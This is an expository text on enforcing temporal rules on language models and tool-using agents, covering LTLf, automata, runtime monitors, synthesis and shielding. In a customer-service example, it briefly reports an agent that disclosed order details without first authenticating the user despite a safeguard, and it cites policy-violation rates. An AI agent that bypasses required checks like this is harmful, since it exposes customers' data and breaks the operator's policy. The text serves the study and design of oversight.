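# Exact enforcement of temporal rules on language models and agents

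## Traces, temporal rules and automata

A temporal rule constrains the order in which events happen, such as "authenticate the customer before reading the customer's record" or "close every case you open". Computer scientists first wrote such rules in formal logic for concurrent programs, and later for business processes and robots. They now apply these rules to language models and to agents, which are language models with access to tools such as databases and payment systems.

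Temporal rules are harder to enforce on language models and agents than on ordinary software, because no programmer wrote down the sequence of events. The sequence comes from many random draws, with probabilities that a neural network recomputes at each step. A rule that has held in nearly every run can still fail in the next one. Exact enforcement is the attempt to rule out such failures.

The basic object throughout is the trace, a finite sequence of events. These events are pieces of text for a language model, and actions and the resulting observations for an agent.

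### How a language model produces a sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual way to choose them is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly makes the most frequent neighbouring pair a new symbol. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), the string abcababc becomes dcddc when d replaces ab, and then ede when e replaces dc. Applied to English, the procedure turns about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of the order of ten thousand tokens, and most common words become single tokens.

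Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This is autoregressive generation. It stops when the draw produces a special end symbol, which Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, treat as one more option at every step. The probability of a complete text y with tokens y₁ to yₙ is then a product:

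p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) · p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

Suppose the model gives "Case" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "closed" a probability of 0.4 after "Case", and the end symbol a probability of 0.2 after "Case closed". The complete reply "Case closed" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. The remaining 0.96 is divided among all other replies, including longer ones that begin with "Case closed".

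A language model defines a probability distribution over finite strings, but it directly gives only the probabilities of the next token. The probability that the finished text will have some property, such as every bracket being closed, is a sum over all the strings that have it. Temporal rules are also properties of whole sequences, and Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that exact conditioning on such properties is computationally intractable for general models.

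### From model to agent

An agent wraps this generator in a loop. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A runtime program sends the text so far to the model and collects its output. If the output contains a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments), the runtime extracts the call and adds it to the text. The tool executes, the runtime appends the result, and the model generates again from the extended text. One agent-level event, such as reading a record, therefore corresponds to many model tokens.

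The agent controls only part of what happens. A lookup may return an error, and a user may refuse to give an email address. Whoever writes the rules also has to decide what counts as one step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each agent action one position in the trace and records a tool's reply with the call that prompted it. "Next" then means the agent's next action. If replies had their own positions, "next" after a tool call would mean the tool's reply.

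*τ-bench* (2024) is a common test bed for such agents. It gives an agent databases, tools for accessing them, a written policy, and a simulated user with a request. Its retail policy, as reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation, by email or by name and zip code, even when the user has already supplied a user ID. The agent may give out information about orders only after authenticating the user.

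Kamath and colleagues report a failure in which an agent looked up an order before authenticating the user. A user named Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and supplied the order number. The agent was running under DynaGuard, a safeguard in which a second language model checks the first one's output against the policy. The agent immediately called the order-lookup tool and disclosed the details without ever checking the user's identity. Looking up an order is a normal part of the job, so inspecting that action without its history would not have revealed a fault.

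### A logic for the order of events

The standard notation for such rules is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines its syntax and semantics and explains how it differs from the older logic over infinite traces.

A formula starts from atoms, basic yes-or-no statements that are true or false at each position of the trace. The usual connectives join them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Four temporal operators then relate one position to others:

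- X φ, "next": there is a next position, and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from now up to, but not including, that one.
- F φ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later position.
- G φ, "always": φ is true now and at every later position up to the end.

Next and until are enough to define the other two operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails from this point on.

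Take an agent whose session consists of five kinds of event: a (authenticate the customer), r (read a record), o (open a case), c (close a case) and n (anything else). Each letter also serves as an atom, true exactly at the positions where that event happens. In the five-event trace n, a, o, r, c, four formulas have these values:

| Formula | 1: n | 2: a | 3: o | 4: r | 5: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
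| X r (the next event is a read) | false | false | true | false | false |
| ¬r U a (no read until an authentication) | true | true | false | false | false |
| F c (a close, now or later) | true | true | true | true | true |
| G ¬r (no read from here on) | false | false | false | false | true |

The verdict on the whole trace is the value at position 1. The second row turns false at position 3 only because no authentication lies ahead of that point, which does not mean that the session broke the rule. In the last column, X r is false because there is no next event. Even "X true" is false there, so the formula ¬X true identifies the last position.

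Some formulas change meaning between infinite and finite traces, because only a finite trace has a last position. On an infinite trace, G F φ ("always eventually φ") requires φ to recur forever. On a finite trace, De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it requires only that φ be true at the last event, because no later event could satisfy F φ there. F G φ is equivalent to G F φ on finite traces. Nesting the operators is still useful on finite traces when a condition stands between them, as in G(ψ → F φ), which requires that whenever ψ happens, φ happens then or later.

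Finite traces are also the natural choice here, because a customer-service session ends, and so does a language model's text, at the end symbol or at a length limit. Infinite traces suit systems that run indefinitely, such as operating systems and network protocols. Business processes also end, and *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) treats the events observed so far as the beginning of a trace that will stop at a length not yet known. If a session could go on forever, no number of observed events could show that the rule "the agent will eventually close the case" had been broken. In a finite session, the rule is broken if the session ends before the agent has closed the case.

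### Two rules for a customer-service agent

Two rules for this agent will serve as the running example.

**Rule A**, no read before authentication: (¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r.

**Rule B**, a close after every open: G(o → F c).

Rule A needs its second half, G ¬r, because the until operator in ¬r U a requires an authentication at some point. In the session n, o, c, the customer asks a general question, the agent opens and closes a case, and nobody reads a record. No authentication happens, so ¬r U a is false, although nothing improper occurred. G ¬r is true of that session, so the session satisfies Rule A.

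Both formulas are standard patterns. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) lists them as Precedence and Response among the templates of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes by their constraints. Its factory example, "do not package until inspection has been completed", has the same form as Rule A. The refund policy that Xiao and colleagues discuss also has this form, since it requires approval before any refund.

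Each formula has a precise meaning, which can be narrower than the English rule. Rule B does not count cases, so the trace o, o, c, in which two cases are opened and one is closed, satisfies it because the single c comes after both opens. Under Rule A, one authentication covers every later read, regardless of whose record is read. The symbol a stands for a successful authentication, so someone has to establish from the tool's reply that it succeeded.

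### The rules as automata

A formula is true or false of a finished trace. Following a rule while the trace is still growing requires a procedure that reads one event at a time, such as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) gives the usual definition in five parts: a finite set of possible events, a finite set of states, one initial state, a transition function that assigns exactly one next state to each pair of state and event, and a subset of accepting states. The automaton starts in the initial state, moves once per event, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

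The DFA of Rule A has three states and begins in "not yet authenticated". From there, a leads to "authenticated", r leads to "violated", and o, c and n leave the state unchanged. Once the automaton reaches "authenticated" or "violated", it stays there. All states except "violated" are accepting.

The traces n, a, r, o, c and n, r, a, o, c contain the same five events, but with the second and third swapped. On the first trace, the automaton stays in "not yet authenticated" after n, moves to "authenticated" on a, and remains there through the read, the open and the close, so it accepts the trace. On the second, it moves to "violated" on r. The authentication that follows has no effect because no event leads out of that state.

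Two states are enough for Rule B, "clear" and "in debt". The automaton starts in "clear", the only accepting state. An o moves it to "in debt", a c moves it back to "clear", and every other event leaves the state unchanged. On the trace a, o, r, c, n, the automaton enters "in debt" at the second event, returns to "clear" at the fourth and stays there, so it accepts the trace. On the trace a, o, r, n, n, it ends in "in debt" and rejects the trace. The two traces share their first three events, and replacing either n in the second trace with a c would make the automaton accept it.

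De Giacomo and colleagues assign a growing trace one of four verdicts: temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated or permanently violated. Rule A starts as temporarily satisfied, and the first a or r makes it either permanently satisfied or permanently violated. Rule B alternates between temporarily satisfied and temporarily violated until the session ends. The system of Xiao and colleagues uses the same distinction to decide when to intervene during a session. It blocks an action only if the action would make a violation permanent, and it treats an unanswered trigger as a pending obligation that becomes a failure if the session closes without the response.

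Several rules can become impossible to satisfy together even though each could still be satisfied on its own. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a ticket-booking process in which a customer who has paid must eventually collect a ticket, and nobody may both collect a ticket and cancel. If a customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels, the cancellation does not change the verdict on any single rule, but no continuation can now satisfy them all. Only an automaton for the whole set of rules detects this. Rules A and B do not conflict in this way, because as long as no read has preceded authentication, the agent can always finish without breaking either rule by closing a case.

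Tracking a rule with an automaton is thus simple, but it does not enforce the rule. The common way to impose a rule on an agent is to write it into the instructions and rely on training. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, agents without any further safeguard kept to the policies in 77.4 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7 per cent with GPT-5, two leading models of late 2025. Better models and heavier penalties in training can make violations rarer but not impossible, because the last step of a typical language model, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero. At a rate of one violation in ten thousand sessions, a service that handles a million sessions would still have about a hundred violations.

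The automaton could also be used to restrict the options during generation. While Rule A is in "not yet authenticated", a program could remove r from the list of options before one is drawn. While Rule B still requires a case to be closed, the program could remove the option to end the session, though this alone does not get the case closed. Can a rule be built into generation this way, so that breaking it is impossible rather than just penalised?

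## What a guarantee promises and which rules can have one

Rule A can be guaranteed because r cannot be drawn while it is off the list of options, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Whether Rule B can be guaranteed depends on who controls the end of the session and whether the close tool works. "Guaranteed" can also mean several things, and a method may provide one without the others.

### Four properties of an enforcement method

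An enforcement method is sound if its output never breaks the formal rule. It is complete if it can still produce every trace the rule permits. It is faithful if it gives each permitted trace the model's probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of all permitted traces add up to one. It makes progress if it finishes within its budget of time and computation.

A method that ends every session immediately is sound for Rules A and B, because an empty session contains no early read and no unclosed case. But it is useless, because the empty session is the only permitted session it can produce. Running the model without any restriction keeps every permitted session possible, but also every forbidden one.

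Suppose a model produces only three sessions: a, r (authenticate, then read) with probability 0.6, r alone with probability 0.3, and n (a general question) with probability 0.1. Rule A forbids the session r. The permitted sessions have a total probability of 0.7, so a faithful method produces a, r with probability 0.6/0.7, about 0.86, and n with probability 0.1/0.7, about 0.14. Choosing between the two permitted sessions with a fair coin is sound and complete, but it produces n three and a half times as often as a faithful method does. A faithful method is always sound and complete, because it gives all the probability to permitted traces and some to each of them.

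A very simple faithful method is to run the model to the end, discard the session if it breaks the rule, and start again. This does not guarantee progress, because no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough. If a share p of the model's sessions obeys the rule, the method needs 1/p attempts on average, which is fewer than two in the example but a million if only one session in a million complies. Adding a fallback restores progress but makes the method less faithful. With p = 0.5 and a limit of ten attempts, a program whose fallback is to end the session at once would use it in one run out of 1,024.

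| Method | Sound | Complete | Faithful | Makes progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End every session at once | yes | no | no | yes |
| Run the model unrestricted, up to a length limit | no | yes | no | yes |
| Pick among the permitted sessions with equal chances | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Resample until a session complies | yes | yes | yes | no |

Soundness and completeness can also depend on different parts of the same system. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes language models write programs meeting a given condition. It checks partial programs during generation and the finished program at the end. The system is sound as long as the final check is reliable, even if the check on partial programs is too lenient and lets the system waste time on dead ends. If the check on partial programs is too strict, it rejects valid programs and the system is no longer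 complete.

Completeness also depends on how a program picks tokens. A program that always takes the most probable token can produce only one text for a given prompt, with or without a rule. Nagy and colleagues therefore require only that the constraint not remove any valid text that the same way of picking tokens could have produced without it.

### Error rates over long traces

Training with a penalty lowers the rate of violations, but a low rate per step can still mean a high rate per trace. If a model complies at 99.9 per cent of steps and its violations are independent, a trace of 1,000 steps has no violations with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A thousand tokens is only a page or two of text. For 99 per cent of such traces to have no violations, the violation rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 steps.

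Real errors are probably not independent, and the share of clean traces depends on how they are distributed. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-step trace contains one error on average. No trace would be clean if each contained exactly one error, but 99.9 per cent would be clean if all the errors fell in one trace out of a thousand. The measured rate also depends on the situations in the test, and a user who deliberately steers an agent towards a violation changes those situations. Soundness covers every possible trace, so neither the correlation of errors nor the mix of users affects it.

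### Safety rules and obligations

A trace breaks Rule A at a specific moment, the early read. Logicians call such a rule a safety property, which means that every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which all continuations break it too. "Safety" here has nothing to do with how much harm a violation does. A program can enforce a safety rule by refusing any event that would complete such a beginning.

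Rule B has no such moment while the session is still running, because it is an obligation that the agent can always postpone. It is called a liveness property, which means that every partial trace can still be extended to satisfy it.

Both kinds of rule can be described in terms of viable prefixes. A prefix, or partial trace, is viable if at least one continuation completes it in a way that satisfies the rule. Under Rule A, a prefix is viable exactly when it contains no early read, so a program that keeps every prefix viable enforces the rule. Under Rule B, every prefix is viable if sessions can be any length, so keeping every prefix viable would not stop the agent from continuing a, o, n, n, n and so on without ever closing the case. To enforce Rule B, the program must therefore be able to keep the session from ending while a case is open, and the session must have a length limit.

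A length limit gives the obligation a deadline. With a limit of five events, the prefix a, o, n, n leaves one event and puts the automaton for Rule B in the state "in debt". Only c keeps the prefix viable, so the program removes the other four events. If the automaton were in "clear" instead, the program would remove only o, because no event would remain in which to close the new case. In general, a prefix is viable when the shortest route from the current automaton state to an accepting state is no longer than the number of events remaining. For Rule B, that route is never longer than one event. If the rule required a separate close for every case, an agent with three open cases would need three remaining events, and the program would have to intervene sooner.

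The limit also has to count something that the program controls. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment, but no monitor can enforce it by halting a program, since time passes anyway. A limit on execution steps is enforceable because the monitor can stop the steps. Similarly, a program can limit an agent to ten more actions, but it cannot stop a ten-minute deadline from passing.

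### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way. His main result is that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A program may stop by itself at any point, so every partial trace that the monitor lets through must be acceptable as a finished trace. The monitor must also reject any bad trace after finitely many steps. Rule B fails the first requirement, because a session that ends after a, o breaks the rule, although a, o, c satisfies it. A halting monitor can either let the o through and risk the session ending there, or halt the agent before the o and also prevent sessions that would have obeyed the rule.

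Halting before the o is still sound. As Schneider notes, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, and the strictest policy forbids everything. The paper's commercial example has the same structure as Rule B. An automaton can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop.

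Other policies cannot be guaranteed because they depend on more than one run. Whether a program leaks information from one variable to another, for example, depends on what it would have done in other runs, so no automaton that reads a single trace can decide it, and LTLf cannot express it as a rule about one trace. A requirement that an agent treat two groups of customers well equally often would have the same problem.

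Several halting monitors running side by side enforce all their safety rules, because halting never breaks a safety rule. Obligations do not combine this way, as the ticket-booking example showed.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the theory to monitors that can edit the trace by withholding an action, releasing it later or inserting a new one. They require such a monitor to be sound and also transparent, which means that when a trace already obeys the rule, the monitor must output an equivalent trace. Transparency is close to completeness, but it applies to a monitor that receives a trace produced by something else.

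An editing monitor can enforce Rule B. It lets the event a through immediately. When the agent opens a case, the monitor withholds the event o and everything after it, while the agent carries on as if those events had happened. When c arrives, the monitor releases everything it withheld. If the session ends before then, only a has reached the outside world, which satisfies the rule. Ligatti and colleagues show that if all traces are finite, such monitors can enforce every rule that the empty trace satisfies and that a program can check on a finished trace.

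This works only for actions that a monitor can withhold. The paper gives email as a counterexample. A monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees the reply, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. Text is easy to withhold before release, so a model that writes a document can be resampled. But an agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out the consequence for tool-using agents with a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes irreversible effect. If the truth values of the atoms are correct, a gate can enforce exactly those safety rules that permit at least one trace and whose viable prefixes its memory can recognise. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot retract a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment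 would disrupt a session in which the confirmation was going to follow. Being able to replace actions does not let a gate enforce any additional rules.

For irreversible actions, the limit is essentially the one Schneider found for halting monitors. Existing systems often guarantee less than this limit allows. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors for agents give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees.

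### When the environment also acts

A program can make a language model produce a particular token by allowing no other. It can also restrict an agent to the tool that closes a case, but the case may stay open because the tool can return an error. Events are therefore either controllable, meaning that the agent or the enforcing program can choose or prevent them, or uncontrollable, like tool errors and customers' messages.

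De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), treat this division as a game between the agent and its environment. A strategy is a function from the environment's moves so far to the agent's next move. It is winning if the resulting trace satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. A rule is realizable if a winning strategy exists, and synthesis is the task of computing one. The agent also decides when the game ends. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) describes a winning strategy as one that brings about a finite trace satisfying the formula and then stops.

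Realizability is a stronger demand than viability. A prefix is viable if one continuation works out well, which may require the environment to cooperate. A winning strategy has to work against every response. (Nagy and colleagues use "realizability" for their check on partial programs, but that check has no opponent and corresponds to viability here.)

To find a winning strategy, De Giacomo and Vardi convert the formula into a DFA and work backwards from its accepting states:

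Win₀ = the accepting states

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ together with every state from which some move of the agent leads into Winᵢ under all responses of the environment

The calculation stops when a round adds no new state, which takes at most as many rounds as the DFA has states. The rule is realizable exactly when the initial state is in the final set.

For Rule B, the result of the calculation depends on how the close tool behaves. The agent can attempt to close the case, and the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds (c) or fails (n). Suppose first that the tool may fail forever. Win₀ contains only "clear". From "in debt", authenticating, reading, opening another case and waiting all leave the automaton in the same state, and an attempt to close may too. No move is certain to lead back to "clear", so the first round adds nothing and the calculation ends.

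Rule B is realizable because the initial state, "clear", is in the winning set. But opening a case leads out of that set, so a strategy can guarantee the rule only by never opening one. A program that checked only viability would allow the o, because some continuation closes the case successfully, and the session could then reach its limit with the case still open.

If the tool never fails more than twice in a row, "in debt" splits into three states, for zero, one and two failures so far. After two failures the next attempt must succeed, so that state joins the winning set in round 1. The state with one failure joins in round 2 and the state with none in round 3. The agent may now open a case if at least three events remain afterwards. It must also use those events for attempts, because an agent that only waits stays in the winning set without reaching "clear". The strategies of De Giacomo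 and Vardi avoid this by always choosing a move that leads to a state that joined in an earlier round.

The guarantee depends entirely on the promise about the tool. If each attempt instead succeeded with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five attempts would fail in one case out of 100,000. A business might well accept that failure rate, but Rule B would not be guaranteed.

### The cost of synthesis, and rules that no strategy can guarantee

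LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of size n. De Giacomo and Vardi attribute this running time to two steps. Translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton (an NFA, in which several next states may be possible) can increase the size exponentially, and turning the NFA into a DFA can do so again. Solving the game on the DFA takes only linear time in the DFA's size.

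This is a worst case, but the automaton for Rule A has three states and the one for Rule B has two. The worst-case complexity class is the same for infinite traces, although converting to a deterministic automaton is much harder in practice. Adding assumptions about the environment, such as a limit on tool failures, does not raise the complexity class either, according to *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026).

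For rules built from yes-or-no atoms, the number of DFA states also bounds how many steps a winning strategy needs, so a designer can set a long enough session limit in advance. Rules about numbers may have no such bound. In an example from *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025), the environment picks a number at the start, and a counter rises by one at each step. The agent must keep the chosen number until the counter reaches it. The agent can always succeed, but it needs as many steps as the chosen number, so any limit set in advance can be too short.

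Some combinations of rules have no winning strategy. Suppose a new rule requires the agent to open a case after every complaint, a session begins with a complaint, and the close tool may fail forever. The agent could guarantee the new rule by opening a case, or Rule B by not opening one, but not both. Classical synthesis then returns "unrealizable" instead of a strategy.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the best available strategy instead, under two meanings of "best". In its example, a robot should visit five rooms. One path leads to Room 1. The other leads either to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5, depending on a switch the robot does not control. The first path is better if the aim is to name in advance the goals the robot will achieve, because only Room 1 is certain. If the aim is to achieve as many goals as possible in the worst case,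 the second path is better, since it always reaches two rooms. Both versions of the problem have the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis. The first meaning seems more useful for compliance rules, since an operator usually wants to know beforehand which rules will hold.

Other approaches relax the assumption of a hostile environment. Cao and colleagues mention best-effort synthesis and strong cyclic planning, which let an agent take advantage of the environment's cooperation when no strategy can guarantee success. Such an agent might open the case and keep trying to close it, which is sensible but gives up soundness.

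### Shielding in reinforcement learning

The same game has a practical use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a shield, a small automaton computed in advance, between the learner and its environment. The shield blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable violation of a safety rule. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

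The designer writes the rule as an automaton and describes how the environment may behave in a second automaton, called the abstraction. The two automata define a game, and the algorithm finds all the game states from which the shielded system can avoid a violation forever. The shield then permits an action only if every possible next observation leads to another such state.

The calculation must account for future steps, because a monitor that waits until a rule is about to be broken can be too late to prevent it. The paper gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at one to two litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at up to one litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above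 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres while nothing flows out.

The shield works whatever the learner does, so nobody has to understand the learner's neural network. It also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues considered also punishing the learner for each unsafe choice. They point out that punishment does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

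The abstraction may be coarse, but the guarantee holds only if it includes every behaviour that the real environment can show. If the inflow ever reached three litres per second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed. For a customer-service agent, the abstraction would have to list the possible outcomes of every tool call, including the easily forgotten case where a call times out but the tool has still done its job.

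Shields of this kind can be very restrictive, because they block any action that carries even a tiny risk of a later violation. Tolerating some risk can make them less restrictive, but it sacrifices a valuable property. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. With zero tolerated risk, a shield can make every policy safe and leave every already safe policy unchanged. For any tolerated risk strictly between zero and one, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

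Their proof uses an environment with only five states. An agent arrives in one of two places with equal probability, and each place offers a harmless action and a disastrous one. The tolerated risk is 50 per cent, so a policy that chooses disaster in only one place is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to fail. If the agent proposes the disastrous action in the first place, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second. Blocking the action interferes with an acceptable policy, while allowing it, and doing the same in the second place, lets the unacceptable policy through. A safe shield can still permit the disastrous action in one of the two places, but someone has to choose which. With zero tolerance this problem does not arise, because the shield can judge each action by where it may lead, regardless of what the agent would have done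 elsewhere.

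## Compiling temporal rules into automata and logical circuits

The automata for Rules A and B are small enough to draw by hand. For most rules, a program has to build the automaton from the formula, and the result can be too large to use. Some methods also need the probability that a rule will hold. Computing it efficiently requires a logical circuit, which is a graph of AND and OR gates equivalent to the rule.

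### From a formula to an automaton

Suppose every session should end with a close followed by one last event, such as a goodbye. **Rule C** therefore requires the second-to-last event to be a close. It is written as F(c ∧ X ¬X true), where ¬X true again marks the last position.

The translation separates what the current event settles from what the rest of the trace must satisfy. F φ is true now if φ is true now, or if there is a next event and F φ is true there. When a close arrives, Rule C is therefore true if exactly one more event follows or if Rule C is true of the remaining events. After any other event, Rule C must be true of the remaining events.

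The result is an NFA with three states, "waiting", "one more" and "end". Every event leads from "waiting" back to "waiting", and a close also leads from "waiting" to "one more". Any event leads from "one more" to "end", the only accepting state, and nothing leads out of "end". An NFA accepts a trace if at least one of the trace's paths finishes in an accepting state. For the trace a, o, c, n, the accepting path is waiting, waiting, waiting, one more, end.

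To get a DFA, the program treats each set of NFA states that the events so far could have reached as a single state:

| DFA state | After a close | After any other event | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| {waiting} | {waiting, one more} | {waiting} | no |
| {waiting, one more} | {waiting, one more, end} | {waiting, end} | no |
| {waiting, end} | {waiting, one more} | {waiting} | yes |
| {waiting, one more, end} | {waiting, one more, end} | {waiting, end} | yes |

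The four states correspond to the four answers to the question of which of the last two events were closes.

These two steps make synthesis doubly exponential. An NFA state is generally a set of requirements on the rest of the trace, because several can be outstanding at once. After an open, for example, Rule B requires both that a close comes later and that Rule B itself holds from the next event on. A formula with n parts can produce up to 2ⁿ such sets. Each DFA state is a set of NFA states, so the DFA can have up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ states.

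A fairly ordinary rule reaches this worst case. Suppose case numbers have k binary digits, each digit is an event, and the number the agent confirms at the end must belong to a case it opened earlier. A formula of length about k² can express this by comparing the digits one at a time. An NFA needs a branch for each number, so its size is of the order of 2ᵏ. A DFA needs a separate state for each set of numbers opened so far, because for any two different sets, some final number is allowed with one and not the other. With three digits there are 8 numbers and 256 sets, and with ten digits there are 1,024 numbers and about 10³⁰⁸ sets.

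A designer can avoid this by storing the opened numbers in a database and giving the rule a single atom, "the confirmed number is in the database". This keeps the automaton tiny, but the guarantee then depends on the database being correct.

### Rules with small NFAs and large DFAs

Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, list ten families of rules about keywords in a text for which the smallest DFA is exponentially larger than the smallest NFA. Three of them are below, with sizes up to a constant factor:

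| Rule | NFA states | DFA states | What the DFA states must distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th token from the end is a keyword | k | 2ᵏ | which of the last k tokens were keywords |
| Some one of m keywords occurs exactly once | m | 3ᵐ | whether each keyword has occurred never, once or more often |
| Some one of m keywords occurs twice, k tokens apart | k × m | mᵏ | which keywords stood at the last k positions |

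Rule C belongs to the first family, with k = 2. For k = 20, the NFA has 21 states and the DFA has about a million. In the second family, the DFA for 20 keywords has about 3.5 billion states.

The second and third families have small NFAs because their rules need to hold for only one of the keywords. The NFA has a separate branch for each keyword and accepts if any branch succeeds. But if all m keywords must occur somewhere in the text, even the smallest NFA needs 2ᵐ states, because it must distinguish every possible set of missing keywords.

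Another family on the list requires a keyword to occur a positive even number of times. LTLf cannot express this because, as Umili and colleagues note, it covers only the "star-free" languages, which are just some of the languages finite automata can recognise, and counting modulo two falls outside them. An author who needs such a rule can write the automaton directly or use an extension of LTLf that includes regular expressions.

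A program can follow a trace without building the full DFA by keeping the set of NFA states that are currently possible and updating it after each event. Each update takes at most about m² steps for an NFA with m states. The program can also test whether a prefix is viable by checking whether any state in the set has a short enough route to an accepting state. The DFA is necessary for tasks that need exactly one path per trace, such as solving the game between agent and environment.

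### Sizes in practice

Reported DFA sizes are usually far below the worst case. Umili and colleagues describe the DFAs of LTLf formulas as often quite small. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites an earlier finding that minimal DFAs tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the NFAs that existing tools build from the same formulas. The NFAs can be larger because they come straight from the translation, without being minimised. The smallest NFA is never larger than the smallest DFA, since every DFA is also an NFA, but finding it is a hard problem, whereas minimising a DFA by merging states that accept the same continuations is fast.

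*LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) also found that the exponential gap between NFA and DFA often did not appear once the DFA was minimal. But one method for agents that cannot observe everything builds a DFA that covers all possible values of the hidden information, and in two benchmark families the program could not finish building this DFA once the size parameter exceeded eight in one family and six in the other.

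These findings apply to the benchmarks researchers chose, many of which combine short patterns. The keyword families show that even one short English sentence can cause a blow-up. An automaton's size is hard to predict from the length of its formula, so the practical course is to build and minimise the automaton before relying on it.

### Combining rules

A program can enforce several rules together by treating the combination of their current DFA states as one state of a larger DFA, called the product. The product accepts a trace when every rule's DFA accepts it. For Rules A and B, the product has 3 × 2 = 6 states. Two of these contain "violated", and since no event leads out of a violation, minimisation merges them and leaves five states.

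Suppose ten rules have the same form as Rule A, each requiring its own approval before its own action. Their product can reach 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Minimisation merges every combination that contains a violation, which leaves 2¹⁰ + 1 = 1,025. With twenty such rules, it reduces about 3.5 billion states to about a million. Even after minimisation, the number of states roughly doubles with each additional rule.

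Combining finished automata still takes less computation than translating one long formula. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) builds three automata from two formulas, one for the environment and one for the goal. One of its methods translates the two formulas separately, then intersects and complements the resulting DFAs, instead of translating three combined formulas. These operations take only polynomial time in the size of the two DFAs.

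A program that only tracks the ten rules does not need the product either, because it can store ten current states and update each separately. A program does need the product, or something equivalent, to detect that the rules can no longer be satisfied together, as in the ticket-booking example, or to compute a strategy for all of them.

*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last task, because large conjunctions of small formulas are common in practice. Some earlier tools build and minimise the whole DFA before solving the game. Others build states only when the game solver reaches them, and neither approach is better on all problems. Li and colleagues' method prunes the game for each small formula before combining the results. A position that the agent cannot win for one rule alone is also lost for the whole set, so the program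 can sometimes detect early that no strategy exists. In the worst case, it still has to combine everything.

### Conditions on transitions and their probability

The five-letter alphabet of the running example is a simplification. A real event sets the truth values of many atoms, such as "the customer is authenticated", "the refund exceeds 100 dollars" and "a manager has approved". Twenty atoms allow about a million different events, and an ordinary DFA needs a transition from every state for each event. A symbolic automaton instead labels each transition with a logical condition on the atoms.

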